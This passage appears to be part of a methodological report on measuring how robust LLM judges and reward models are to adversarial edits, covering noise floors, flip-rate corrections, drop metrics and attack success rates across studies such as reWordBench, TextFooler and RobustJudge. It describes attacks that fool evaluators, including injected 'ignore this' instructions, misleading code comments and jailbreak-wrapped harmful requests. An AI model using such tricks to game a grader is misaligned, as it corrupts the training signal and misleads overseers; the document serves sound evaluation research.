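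Flip rates also varied widely around his average. The median pair had a flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs. The answers in his pairs were also unusually close in quality. When the judges graded them separately, the average gap between paired answers was below 0.4 on a 10-point scale. A noise floor measured on such pairs would be far too high for a test set with obvious differences, so the tester should measure it on the same items that the attack will use.

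The tester also needs to control the order of the responses. Yagubyan's shuffling could make a judge's verdicts look unstable when the judge was consistently favouring the first response. In TASTE, reversing the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, by contrast, the flip rate was nearly the same in both orders (2.86% and 2.89%). To keep position bias out of the noise floor, the tester can use the same order for each item in every run, or run both orders and average the results each time. The attacked run must use the same method.

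Replies that the tester's program cannot read can also look like changed verdicts. In another of Ayyagari's pilots, the program failed to extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's replies. The main experiment solved this by requiring the judges to return one of three fixed options.

Two clean runs are enough to estimate the average noise floor if there are many items, but identifying the unstable items takes many more runs. A verdict that changes 5% of the time has a 60% chance of being the same in all ten runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Yagubyan found that it took an average of 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the majority verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability, and 15 runs for the least stable pairs.

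### Evaluators that repeat themselves exactly

A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, because scoring involves no random sampling. Small differences in the arithmetic can alter the last few digits, but they will change a verdict only when the two responses have almost equal scores. Repeating the clean run will therefore give a noise floor close to zero, even for a reward model that has learned nothing.

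For example, imagine a reward model that scores each response by applying an arbitrary formula to its characters. Its accuracy on balanced pairs is 50%, and it repeats every verdict perfectly when the input is unchanged. But any edit, even an extra space, produces a new arbitrary score, so about half of its verdicts change. A tester who compared this with a noise floor of zero would mistake the model's sensitivity to any edit for an effect specific to the attack.

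The control should be a harmless edit that leaves the right answer unchanged, is unrelated to the weakness the attack exploits, and alters about as much of the text as the attack does. If the attack pads the worse response to exploit a preference for length, the control could replace a similar number of words with synonyms while keeping the length the same. If the attack adds a confident claim to one response, the control could add an equally long neutral sentence in the same place. Several different controls are better than one, because any single edit may unexpectedly affect the evaluator's verdicts.

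A high flip rate under the control, which makes only harmless edits, is itself evidence that an evaluator is unstable. Reward models often fail *reWordBench*, which consists of such edits. When Yagubyan reworded judges' instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases, which covered ten questions. Each majority came from 20 runs, so ordinary run-to-run variation probably explains only some of those changes. Testers should therefore report the flip rates from repeated runs and from harmless edits separately. If they only subtracted the harmless-edit rate from the attack's flip rate, an evaluator that any edit could disturb might seem unaffected by the attack.

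### Correcting the flip rate

Suppose F is the flip rate between a clean run and an attacked run, and n is the noise floor. F − n is a reasonable first estimate of the attack's effect, but it is too low because on some items the attack and the noise both change the verdict. With only two possible verdicts, the second change cancels the first, and the tester sees no flip.

Let t be the probability that the attack changes the verdict the evaluator would otherwise have given on that run. The tester sees a flip when the attack changes the verdict and the noise does not, or the other way round. If the two are independent,

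F = t(1 − n) + n(1 − t) = n + t(1 − 2n).

Rearranging gives the attack's own flip rate:

t = (F − n) / (1 − 2n).

With F = 0.20 and n = 0.08, the result is 0.12/0.84, or 14.3%.

In 1925 the entomologist W. S. Abbott published a nearly identical correction for testing insecticides, which allows for the insects that would have died without treatment. In the present notation it is (F − n)/(1 − n), which gives 13.0% for the same numbers. The formulas differ because an attack can reverse a verdict that noise has already changed, whereas poison cannot revive a dead insect. Abbott's formula therefore gives a slightly low result for evaluators with two possible verdicts. With three verdicts, such as A, B and tie, a second change restores the original only some of the time. If it does so half the time, the denominator becomes 1 − 1.5n and the result is 13.6%.

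The choice of formula hardly matters when the noise floor is low, but when it is high, even the right formula gives a very uncertain answer. The table shows what a tester would see if an attack's own flip rate were 20%. The intervals assume 1,000 items and treat the errors in F and n as independent.

| Noise floor | Observed flip rate | 95% interval for the attack's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.2% | 20% ± 3 points |
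| 8% | 24.8% | 20% ± 3 points |
| 20% | 32.0% | 20% ± 5 points |
| 40% | 44.0% | 20% ± 18 points |
| 45% | 47.0% | 20% ± 36 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | cannot be estimated |

At a noise floor of 50%, the observed flip rate is 50% whatever the attack does, and the formula divides 0 by 0. The know-or-guess evaluator with a clean accuracy of 55% is close to this point, with a noise floor of 45%. For that evaluator, 1,000 items are far too few to tell a harmless attack from a serious one.

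The derivation uses the same noise floor n for every item, but the repeated runs show that some items are much noisier than others. The formula still gives a weighted average of the attack's effect over all items, with each item weighted by 1 minus twice its own noise floor. A perfectly stable item has a weight of 1 and a pure guess has a weight of 0, so the result mainly describes the verdicts the evaluator gives reliably.

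The three evaluators in the earlier table knew 90%, 50% and 10% of the items. An attack that erased 40% of each evaluator's knowledge would produce observed flip rates of 23%, 35% and 47%, against noise floors of 5%, 25% and 45%. After the correction, all three have a flip rate of 20%, because an erased verdict becomes a guess and half of those guesses differ from the original. The correction removes the effect of unequal knowledge if the tester has enough items to use it on the weakest evaluator. It does not show whether the changed verdicts were originally right, so the tester still needs to measure accuracy.

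### Comparing a judge with its own clean verdict

Some researchers hope to avoid measuring the noise floor by comparing each judge with itself. Ryu and colleagues did this when they studied how typing errors, slang and missing punctuation affect judgements of social bias. They counted a flip whenever a judge's verdict on the noisy text differed from its verdict on the original. They write that judges are inconsistent even on clean text, and that using the original verdict as the baseline "factors out that instability".

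Suppose an evaluator guesses at random, answering "neither" half the time and naming each person a quarter of the time, in the same proportions as the labels. Its verdicts on the original and the noisy text will differ 62.5% of the time, even though the typing errors have no effect on it. Using its own clean verdict as the baseline therefore removes none of this instability.

The baseline does remove the effect of a judge's standing preferences. On the original texts, Llama-3.1-8B chose the second person about twice as often as the first, while Gemma-4-12B leaned slightly toward the first. If Ryu and colleagues had compared every judge with one shared set of answers, they would have counted those preferences as effects of the noisy text.

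Instability between runs was probably not a problem for three of the four judges. They ran on the researchers' own machines and always produced the most probable output, so a second clean run should have given nearly the same verdicts. The researchers could still have asked how much of the effect was specific to typing errors. At the intensity closest to real user text, typing errors changed 10.7% of Llama's verdicts and missing punctuation changed 4.3%. If missing punctuation is the harmless control, the correction leaves about 7% for typing errors. Some of that 7% may be because the typing errors altered more of the words.

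The fourth judge, GPT-5.4, is a commercial model that the researchers could not run themselves. Its flip rate stayed between 1.7% and 2.1% across all five kinds of noise, while Llama's ranged from 4.3% to 12.3%. The rate would be nearly constant if many of the flips had nothing to do with the noise, but it could also be nearly constant if the judge were very robust. Ayyagari's judges had noise floors from 0.13% to nearly 10% on a similar kind of service, so either explanation is possible. Ryu and colleagues rank Gemma, with flip rates from 0.7% to 1.8%, as more robust than GPT-5.4, but this ranking depends on which explanation is right. If GPT-5.4 had a noise floor of 1%, its corrected rates would be about equal to Gemma's for missing punctuation and lower for the other four kinds of noise.

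Random instability is less of a threat to the study's main finding, which is that noisy text turned neutral verdicts into biased ones far more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. Such instability should produce about as many changes in each direction, so it could reduce this imbalance but is very unlikely to have caused it.

A second clean run of GPT-5.4 on the same 3,822 texts would settle the question about its ranking. If the noise floor is 1%, the run would measure it to within about 0.3 percentage points. The texts come from 42 questions with different names filled in, so the estimate would be somewhat less precise if verdicts on similar texts tend to flip together.

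## Absolute drop, relative drop and the share of above-chance accuracy lost

A corrected flip rate counts the verdicts that an attack changed, whether they were originally right or wrong. Measuring how much worse the evaluator became requires comparing its accuracy before the attack, a0, with its accuracy under attack, a1. The absolute drop is a0 − a1. The relative drop divides that difference by a0, and the above-chance share divides it by a0 − c, where c is chance accuracy. Each measure is the best choice in some circumstances.

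### What each metric is good for

The absolute drop measures extra errors. If a developer uses an evaluator to label 10,000 pairs of responses, a drop of 15 points means 1,500 more wrong labels, whether the evaluator started at 95% or at 70%. This makes it the right measure when every error matters equally, for example because a person has to find and correct each one. It is also the fairest comparison when an attack works only on items that every evaluator normally gets right, since the attack then turns the same number of correct verdicts into errors for each evaluator. Because it involves no division, it never gives absurd values, even for very weak evaluators.

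The relative drop is the loss divided by the evaluator's score before the attack. It has no units, so a tester can calculate it for accuracy, for the share of tasks an agent completes or for a translation score, and compare the results. It also compares evaluators fairly when an attack destroys correct verdicts regardless of how the evaluator reached them. Suppose an attack makes a judge's reply unreadable on 20% of items, and the tester counts unreadable replies as wrong. A judge with 95% accuracy falls to 76%, and one with 55% falls to 44%. The relative drop is 20% for both, but the absolute drops are 19 and 11 points, and the shares of above-chance accuracy lost are 42% and 220%.

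The above-chance share compares the loss with what the evaluator would lose if the attack reduced it to guessing. In the know-or-guess model, it equals the proportion of the evaluator's knowledge that the attack erases. It also matters for training, because a correct verdict pushes the model being trained toward the better response and a wrong verdict pushes it toward the worse one. If these pushes are about equally strong, the net push is proportional to the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones. When an evaluator falls from 70% to 55% accuracy, the net number of useful pushes per 100 pairs falls from 40 to 10. The evaluator loses 75% of its value as a training signal, although it gives only about 21% fewer correct verdicts.

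The two ratios differ by a multiplier that depends only on clean accuracy and chance:

share of above-chance accuracy lost = relative drop × a0 / (a0 − c).

| Test format | Chance | Clean accuracy | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 categories | 0.1% | 54% | 1.002 |
| 10 categories | 10% | 91% | 1.12 |
| Four options | 25% | 45% | 2.25 |
| Pairs | 50% | 95% | 2.1 |
| Pairs | 50% | 70% | 3.5 |
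| Pairs | 50% | 55% | 11 |

Two evaluators with the same clean accuracy on the same test have the same multiplier, so all three metrics rank them in the same order. The choice of metric matters only when their clean accuracies differ, and it matters most on pairs.

### How reWordBench measures robustness

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by altering the items of RewardBench, which was then the standard test of reward models. The 28 alterations fall into three groups. Nine use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text, adding a random web address, or copying the better response into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Ten imitate noise in real text, including paraphrases, typos, speech-recognition mistakes, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target particular subjects. Four alter Python code, one alters arithmetic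 answers, and four wrap a harmful request in a well-known prompt for bypassing a model's safety rules.

Some of these edits could fairly lower a response's score, since putting quotation marks around an answer, for instance, is bad style. Wu and colleagues therefore look mainly at whether the better response still scores higher than the worse one, because editing both should not change their order. Their metric is the absolute drop in this ranking accuracy. They calculate it only on items where an edit applies and had some effect, so a0 and a1 are always measured on the same items. They designed the edits by hand without reference to any particular model, and they expect attacks tuned to one reward model to do more damage.

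Top-ranked reward models on RewardBench lost accuracy regardless of their size or type. Among the seven that output a score directly, the one with the highest clean accuracy was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 alterations, so choosing by clean accuracy would usually have meant choosing the wrong model.

Wu and colleagues then tried to train a more robust reward model. The standard model learned to predict the rating s of each response y to a prompt x. For the paraphrase-trained model, they had a language model reword every response and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently. With y′ as the reworded response and r as the model's score, training minimised the average of

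(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards consistency. A model could reduce the second term to zero by giving every response the same score, which would make it perfectly consistent but useless. Wu and colleagues similarly write that a robustness metric needs a quality metric beside it, because "a perfectly robust but low-quality model would not be useful". They use attacked accuracy as the quality metric rather than clean accuracy on RewardBench, because a reward model that had merely memorised the benchmark could score 100% on the original items and 0% on the altered ones.

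### The same results in three metrics

The next table lists the accuracies and absolute drops that Wu and colleagues published for the two models. It also includes the relative drop and the share of above-chance accuracy lost, calculated here with chance at 50%. The Chat Hard items are conversations with subtly different responses, and the Reasoning items cover code and arithmetic. Some absolute drops are off by 0.1 from the difference between the listed accuracies because of rounding.

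| Items | Reward model | Clean | Attacked | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Above-chance share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 16% | 35% |
| Chat | Paraphrase-trained | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 9% | 20% |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 24% | 81% |
| Chat Hard | Paraphrase-trained | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 13% | 53% |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11% | 27% |
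| Safety | Paraphrase-trained | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 7% | 20% |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 24% | 57% |
| Reasoning | Paraphrase-trained | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 19% | 45% |

The standard model's accuracy drops by nearly the same number of points on Chat and Chat Hard, but it remains 28 points above chance on Chat and only 4 on Chat Hard. The absolute drops alone therefore don't show that the alterations make the model almost worthless for training on subtle conversations.

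Which category loses the most accuracy depends on the metric. Reasoning has the largest absolute drop, Chat Hard loses the largest share of its above-chance accuracy, and the two tie for the largest relative drop at 24%. A developer would look at Reasoning to see where the alterations caused the most new mistakes, and at Chat Hard to see where the model has stopped being useful.

The metrics also give different estimates of how much the paraphrase training helped. On Chat Hard, it cut the absolute drop almost in half, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but cut the share of above-chance accuracy lost by only about a third, from 81% to 53%. The estimates differ because a model's drop can shrink through higher accuracy on altered inputs or lower accuracy on clean ones. The paraphrase-trained model scored 3.6 points higher than the standard one on altered inputs and 4.2 points lower on clean inputs. More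 than half of the reduction in the drop therefore came from lower clean accuracy, which is not a benefit. On Chat and Reasoning, most of the reduction came from higher accuracy on altered inputs.

On Safety, the paraphrase-trained model had the smaller drop entirely because it started from a lower accuracy, and it was still the less accurate of the two models under attack. Dividing the drop by a0 or by a0 − c does not correct for this, because the paraphrase-trained model has the smaller loss by all three metrics. Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data, which contain no conversations chosen for safety. This is only a partial explanation, because the data also contain no code or arithmetic chosen to improve reasoning, yet attacked accuracy on Reasoning rose.

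Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy on Chat Hard by 6.6 points and the paraphrase-trained model's by 6.4, a difference too small to matter. These losses are 32% and 39% of the models' respective above-chance accuracy, so by this measure the paraphrase-trained model looks slightly worse at handling paraphrases. The safest reading is that the training did not help with paraphrases of these items, and that its benefit on Chat Hard came from the other alterations.

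There is some evidence that paraphrase training was worth the loss in clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested the reward models' usefulness directly, which no drop metric does, by using each one to pick the best of 64 responses from a language model. Other language models then compared the picks, and the paraphrase-trained model's picks won up to 59% of the comparisons with the standard model's.

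Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) report relative drops on reWordBench in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, trains reward models on pairs that differ in one real quality, such as factual accuracy, and on pairs in which neither response answers the question and the right verdict is a tie. They report a drop of 19.78% for Crome from RewardBench to their own reconstruction of reWordBench, compared with 21.54% for an earlier method, RRM. These percentages are not directly comparable with the drops that Wu and colleagues publish, which are in percentage points.

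Srivastava and colleagues ran a further experiment in which a different language model wrote the extra training pairs. They give the average accuracies on both benchmarks, which is enough to calculate all three metrics.

| Training method | RewardBench | reWordBench | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Above-chance share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 | 26% | 67% |
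| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 | 22% | 55% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 | 20% | 49% |

All three metrics give the same order. Crome's lead over RRM is 0.6 points by absolute drop and about 6 points by above-chance share. The larger number is not stronger evidence, because it comes from the same accuracies on a different scale, and any uncertainty in them grows by the same factor. The RewardBench accuracy is a plain average of four categories, whereas the reWordBench accuracy is an average over alterations, several of which apply only to code, arithmetic or safety. Part of each drop may come from this change in the mix of items.

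### Why many benchmarks divide by clean accuracy

The relative drop became common in research on adversarial text partly because of *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark first called PromptBench. *PromptRobust* altered the instructions given to language models, using typing errors, synonyms, irrelevant additions and rewordings. The same instruction is used for every item in a test, so a single altered word can affect them all. The benchmark measured the damage with the performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the total score with the altered instruction divided by the total score with the original. When the score is accuracy, this is the relative drop.

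They chose a ratio because their 13 datasets use different metrics and the models start from different scores. Classification uses accuracy, reading comprehension uses F1 (which measures word overlap with the right answer), and translation uses BLEU (which measures overlap with a reference translation). Subtracting chance would be awkward because F1 and BLEU have no obvious chance level, and chance accuracy varies from 25% to 50% among the classification datasets.

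Ignoring chance accuracy affects comparisons of drop rates across datasets, as the results for one model, Flan-T5-large, illustrate. The last column of the table is an estimate, with chance accuracy set to one divided by the number of possible answers. It also uses clean accuracies averaged over all the instructions, whereas the attacks started from the best instructions.

| Dataset | Chance | Clean accuracy | Drop rate | Above-chance share lost |
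|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 50% | 86.7% | 9% | 21% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 50% | 62.3% | 13% | 66% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 45.3% | 11% | 25% |
| Mathematics | about 0% | 14.2% | 24% | 24% |

The attacks hurt mathematics about twice as much as general knowledge when measured by drop rate, but equally when measured by the share of above-chance accuracy lost. General knowledge and WNLI have similar drop rates, 11% and 13%, but on WNLI the model lost around two-thirds of its small above-chance accuracy. The WNLI share is a very rough estimate, because the dataset has only 71 items here and the model started about nine correct answers above chance.

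Subtracting chance would not always have improved the measure, because some of the models that Zhu and colleagues tried had clean accuracies far below chance. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, averaged 21% on a set of film reviews with two possible labels, and Dolly averaged 0.5% on QQP. Guessing would get about half right on either task, so the models' replies probably often contained neither of the permitted labels. Zhu and colleagues left Dolly out of the attacks but kept Vicuna, whose drop rate on the film reviews was 83%. If Vicuna started from its average of 21%, it ended near 4%. The share of above-chance accuracy it lost would then be about −60%, and a negative share normally means that the evaluator improved.

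The chance level assumes that an evaluator always returns one of the permitted verdicts. If it can fail to do so, the tester should count unreadable replies separately or give each one half a point, as with ties. Otherwise an attack that only breaks the format of the replies will look like one that reversed the evaluator's verdicts.

The drop rate can mislead when clean accuracy is close to zero, because it can never exceed 100% but has no lower limit. Suppose one instruction falls from 60% accuracy to 30%, a drop rate of 50%, and another rises from 2% to 10%, a drop rate of −400%. The average drop rate is −175%, which suggests a large improvement, although average accuracy fell from 31% to 20%. Zhu and colleagues report an average of −139% for Vicuna on instructions altered to mislead Flan-T5-large, with a standard deviation of 567%. They interpret similar results as unexpected improvements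 in Vicuna's performance, but a few instructions with very low starting scores could produce such results on their own. Averaging the accuracies before taking the ratio avoids the problem and gives a drop rate of 35% in the example.

*ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same ratio for image classifiers that save memory by storing each weight as +1 or −1. Because these networks differ in clean accuracy, it divides attacked accuracy by clean accuracy, which is the same as 1 minus the relative drop, and averages the result over several attacks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the models had clean accuracies from 54% to 69%, so subtracting the chance level of 0.1% would barely change the ratio.

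On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, chance is 10%, and the difference between the measures shows when attacked accuracy is low. Under a simple one-step attack, a network called ReCU had an accuracy of about 13%. It kept 14.5% of its clean accuracy but only 4% of its accuracy above chance. Attacks can also push accuracy below chance. Zhao and colleagues found that as attacks grew stronger, accuracy levelled off at about 10% under the one-step attack but fell almost to zero under attacks that adjusted the image repeatedly. Zero is therefore a sensible reference point when an attacker can search for the worst change to each image.

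Even here, the ratio can mislead a reader who wants the most accurate classifier. Under one attack on ImageNet, the network XNOR++ fell from 54.6% accuracy to about 45%, while ReActNet fell from 60.1% to about 49%. ReActNet was more accurate under attack, although XNOR++ kept a slightly larger share of its original accuracy (83.1%, compared with 81.5%). Laugros and colleagues compared such ratios only between models of similar clean accuracy, so they would probably have excluded this comparison.

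### Where the above-chance share breaks down

The above-chance share divides by a0 − c, so it becomes unstable as clean accuracy approaches chance. In every mathematics item in RewardBench, the right answer appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Wu and colleagues suspected that reward models had learned to prefer the box, so they swapped the two formats. The swap lowered the accuracy of one leading model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from 95% to 73%. QRM-Llama3.1-8B, which starts close to chance, fell from 55% to 53%. The relative drops are about 24% and 4%, which makes QRM look much more robust, but the above-chance shares are about 50% and 40%, which makes the two models look similar.

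The 40% is very imprecise, though, because the published figures are rounded to two decimal places. QRM's clean accuracy could be between 54.5% and 55.5%, and its drop between 1.5 and 2.5 points. Rounding alone allows a share between 27% and 56%, and sampling error widens that range much further. These figures can't establish which model lost a larger share of its above-chance accuracy.

This example also shows that above-chance accuracy does not always reflect skill. Some of Skywork's 45 points above chance probably came from preferring the boxed answer, which is always correct in the original items. Swapping the formats makes that preference favor the wrong answer, so part of the model's loss is accuracy it had gained from a flaw in the benchmark.

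The share of above-chance accuracy lost has no useful meaning when clean accuracy is at or below chance. This was the case for several of the reward models that Srivastava and colleagues trained from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. For four of the Gemma-2-2B models and one larger model, the table shows the share each would lose if an attack lowered its accuracy by 5 points.

| Reward model and items | Clean accuracy | Share lost in a 5-point drop |
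|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training, Chat Hard | 33.3% | −30% |
| Small, RRM, Chat Hard | 43.8% | −80% |
| Small, Crome, Chat Hard | 50.0% | undefined |
| Small, Crome, Safety | 55.1% | 97% |
| Large, Crome, Safety | 87.1% | 13% |

The loss of accuracy is the same in every row. A program that calculated the share and sorted the rows by it would put the second row first, as if the attack had improved that evaluator the most.

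Different problems arise when attacked accuracy falls below chance. One alteration in reWordBench adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the faulty one, without changing what either program does. Under this alteration, the accuracy of GRM-Llama3.2-3B, another reward model that Wu and colleagues tested, fell from 96% to 10%, and QRM's fell from 70% to 18%. The two models lost 187% and 260% of their above-chance accuracy, respectively. A share above 100% means that the evaluator picks the worse response more often than not, and its margins can help explain this reversal.

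QRM's share is larger because its clean accuracy is lower, not because the comments misled it more. An evaluator that gets everything wrong loses the largest possible share, a0 / (a0 − c). This maximum rises as clean accuracy falls, from 209% at a clean accuracy of 96% to 350% at 70% and 1,100% at 55%. Dividing each evaluator's share by its maximum gives the relative drop, which is 90% for GRM and 74% for QRM. Once evaluators have fallen below chance, the relative drop is therefore the better of the two ratios for comparing them, since it runs from 0 to 100% for all of them.

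Capping the share at 100% would be a mistake because it would hide the change from a useless evaluator to a harmful one. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on their consistency penalty and tested the resulting models with the alteration that copies the better response into the prompt and says to ignore it. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%, a share of 161%. At the weight they used elsewhere, it fell from 82.6% to 65.8%, a share of 52%. At twice that weight, it fell from 80.2% to 72.0%, a share of 27%. The absolute drops of 57.3, 16.9 and 8.1 points show the same progress, but they don't show that only the first model had begun to favour the worse response.

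Averages can hide such reversals. The standard model's loss of 81% on Chat Hard is an average over 19 alterations. The model lost 32% under paraphrasing and an average of 83% under the other 18. It may have kept most of its skill under some of those 18 and fallen below chance under others. A tester who reports an average should also report the lowest attacked accuracy and the alteration that caused it.

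Gains can also cancel losses in an average. Wu and colleagues list every result for ten reward models. Under five of the nine template alterations, one of these models, QRM, either gained about 4 points or more in accuracy or stayed almost level. Its plain average drop over the nine is about −2 points, and the next smallest is nearly 6. QRM is therefore the most robust of the ten by this measure, but its average attacked accuracy is about 72%, compared with 88% for the best model.

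QRM's results on code suggest that its baseline accuracy was wrong. When every line of both programs carried the comment "bad", its accuracy rose from 70% to 91%. A comment that carries no information should not improve an evaluator so much. QRM also scored only 55% on RewardBench's mathematics items, which is odd for a model in the top ten of that benchmark's ranking. The model may have needed its input in a different format, in which case the clean run produced too low an a0 and all three metrics understate the damage. A large negative drop is a good reason to check the clean run before interpreting anything else.

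For an evaluator within a few points of chance, the tester can report its distance from chance before and after the attack instead of a ratio. For QRM on the mathematics items, that would be "5 points above chance when clean, 3 points above chance under attack". Readers can then see that the evaluator had very little skill to lose, which they couldn't tell from a relative drop of 4% or a 40% loss of above-chance accuracy.

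## Flip rates on correct and on confidently correct items

Researchers who attack language classifiers have usually reported the attack success rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that the attack turns wrong. This metric works well for accurate classifiers. For an evaluator near chance, it can be high even when the attack had no effect, because most of the initially correct verdicts are lucky guesses. Testers can avoid this problem by attacking only items that the evaluator reliably gets right, as long as they take the baseline from separate clean runs.

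### What the success rate divides by

TextFooler is an attack that tries synonyms for the words that matter most to a classifier and stops when the verdict changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ran it on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. The accuracy of one classifier, which decides whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.3% to 3.5%. They report a success rate of 95.8%, which is the 80.8-point drop divided by the original accuracy of 84.3%. Counting texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack as successes would have raised the rate to 96.5%.

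In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) put 16 published attacks, including TextFooler, into one software library. The library's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives the denominators for one run on 200 film reviews. The classifier misjudged 43 of the reviews, so the library did not attack those. Of the other 157, the attack changed the classifier's verdict on 128 and failed on 29.

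| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 157/200 | 78.5% |
| Attack success rate | 128/157 | 81.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 29/200 | 14.5% |

The relative drop is (78.5 − 14.5)/78.5, which is also 81.5%. In general, suppose the evaluator gives R right verdicts in the clean run. If b of them turn wrong under attack and g wrong verdicts turn right, then

attack success rate = b/R, and relative drop = (b − g)/R.

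The library leaves wrong verdicts alone, so g is 0 and the two metrics are equal.

It makes sense to exclude items that the evaluator gets wrong before the attack, because the attack did not cause those errors. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) excluded misclassified images when they compared 18 image classifiers in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*. The exclusion also settles the disagreement about definitions that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe, because if the original verdict is right and the edit preserves the right answer, any changed verdict is wrong.

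Edits do not always preserve the right answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running", which no longer follows from the original text. They asked people to label original and altered texts, and the labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. Some of the attack's successes are therefore correct verdicts on texts whose meaning had changed. The share is probably below 15% even for sentence pairs, since people also disagree about unaltered texts.

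The success rate equals the relative drop, so it can also improve when a classifier gets worse. Morris and colleagues trained one small classifier in the ordinary way, to a clean accuracy of 77.3%, and another on texts altered by TextFooler, to a clean accuracy of 61.9%. They published the accuracies under attack in the next table, and the success rates follow from them.

| Attack | Ordinary: accuracy under attack | Ordinary: success rate | TextFooler-trained: accuracy under attack | TextFooler-trained: success rate |
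|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 2.2% | 97% | 29.6% | 52% |
| Typing errors | 59.0% | 24% | 52.6% | 15% |
| Word swaps (HotFlip) | 64.6% | 16% | 55.8% | 10% |

Training the classifier on TextFooler clearly helped against that attack. With the training, the other two attacks' success rates fell by more than a third, but the classifier was 6 to 9 points less accurate under those attacks than it was without the training. Its accuracy before any attack was 15 points lower, so it had fewer correct verdicts to lose.

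Even with the denominator fixed, a success rate applies only to one trained copy of a model. The published rate for TextFooler against BERT, a language model often used for classification, was 85.0% on IMDB film reviews. When Morris and colleagues ran their own version of the attack on their own trained copy, it succeeded every time in a test of 100 reviews. If the true rate had been 85%, about 90 successes in a row would occur less than once in a million tests. The difference must come from the copy of BERT or the software.

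### When wrong verdicts can also become right

Tests of judges often apply the same edit to every item, including those the judge gets wrong, so g is no longer 0. This makes little difference for an accurate evaluator, which has few wrong verdicts to change, but a very large difference for one whose accuracy is near chance.

When an attack erases 40% of the knowledge of the evaluator that knows 10% of the items, the attack's success rate is 44.5%, but the relative drop in accuracy is only 3.6%. Out of 1,000 items, 245 of the evaluator's 550 right verdicts turn wrong and 225 of its 450 wrong verdicts turn right, a net loss of 20 right verdicts.

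A tester who followed TextAttack's rule and skipped the 450 wrong items would report 30.5% accuracy under attack, whereas attacking all 1,000 items would give 53%. Under that rule, even an attack that had no effect would seem to lower accuracy from 55% to 32.5%, because lucky guesses could turn wrong but unlucky guesses would never be retested.

Some studies of judges use neither denominator. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built RobustJudge, a framework for testing language-model judges, which has two metrics called attack success rate. The pairwise one sets an attacked response against a reference response, shows the judge both orders, and counts every verdict that does not choose the reference. With N items,

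pairwise rate = (failures in one order + failures in the other) / 2N.

This rate also counts items on which the judge had not chosen the reference before the attack, so it equals 1 minus attacked accuracy. A judge with a clean accuracy of 55% would have a rate of 45% even if the attack did nothing.

RobustJudge's pointwise metric is for judges that grade one response at a time on a scale up to 10. Let s be the judge's score and q the response's quality according to an automatic measure. The attack succeeds on an item if

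(s after − s before)/10 − (q after − q before) > 0.

Subtracting the change in quality is sensible, since an attack might improve the response. But any positive result counts as a success, however small. If a judge's scores moved up and down at random, an attack with no effect could count as successful on nearly half the items.

The two metrics give very different results for the same judge. On 30 translation items, 15 attacks on Llama-3.3-70B had an average success rate of 61% by the pointwise metric and 4% by the pairwise one. Seven of the attacks had a pairwise rate of 0%. Unless those attacks made the judge more accurate, it must have preferred the reference almost every time before the attacks, so the missing clean baseline matters little here. It would matter a great deal on harder pairs. For example, the best model on *TASTE*, the test of research judgement, matched 60% of the labels,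 which would be a success rate of 40% before any attack.

### Lucky verdicts and searching attacks

Of the 550 right verdicts in the example, 450 were lucky guesses. The evaluator's accuracy on those 550 items is 100% because they were selected for being right, but in a second clean run it would score 59% on them. The 41-point drop comes entirely from guessing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any group chosen for a good result that was partly due to chance.

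The problem is worse when an attack searches for an edit that works. In the documentation's example, the program needed an average of 32.7 queries to find a successful one. A classifier that always gives the same text the same verdict makes an error on that text every time, so the errors the search finds are real. A judge with random variation gives the search a new chance of an error at every query. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on some item, whatever the wording. The probability of at least one error in 33 independent queries is

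1 − 0.95³³ = 82%.

A tester would record a success rate of about 82% on such items, even though no edit had any effect. On items where the judge is guessing, the search would almost always succeed. To prevent this, the tester can have the judge assess the final altered text in several fresh runs and count a success only if most of those verdicts are wrong.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a related problem in tests that use a judge to decide whether an attack on another model worked. Such tests usually count an attack as successful as soon as the judge flags any output as harmful, so one false alarm can make a failed attack look successful. The researchers found the results more reliable when they collected several flagged outputs for each request, which made it more likely that at least one was really harmful.

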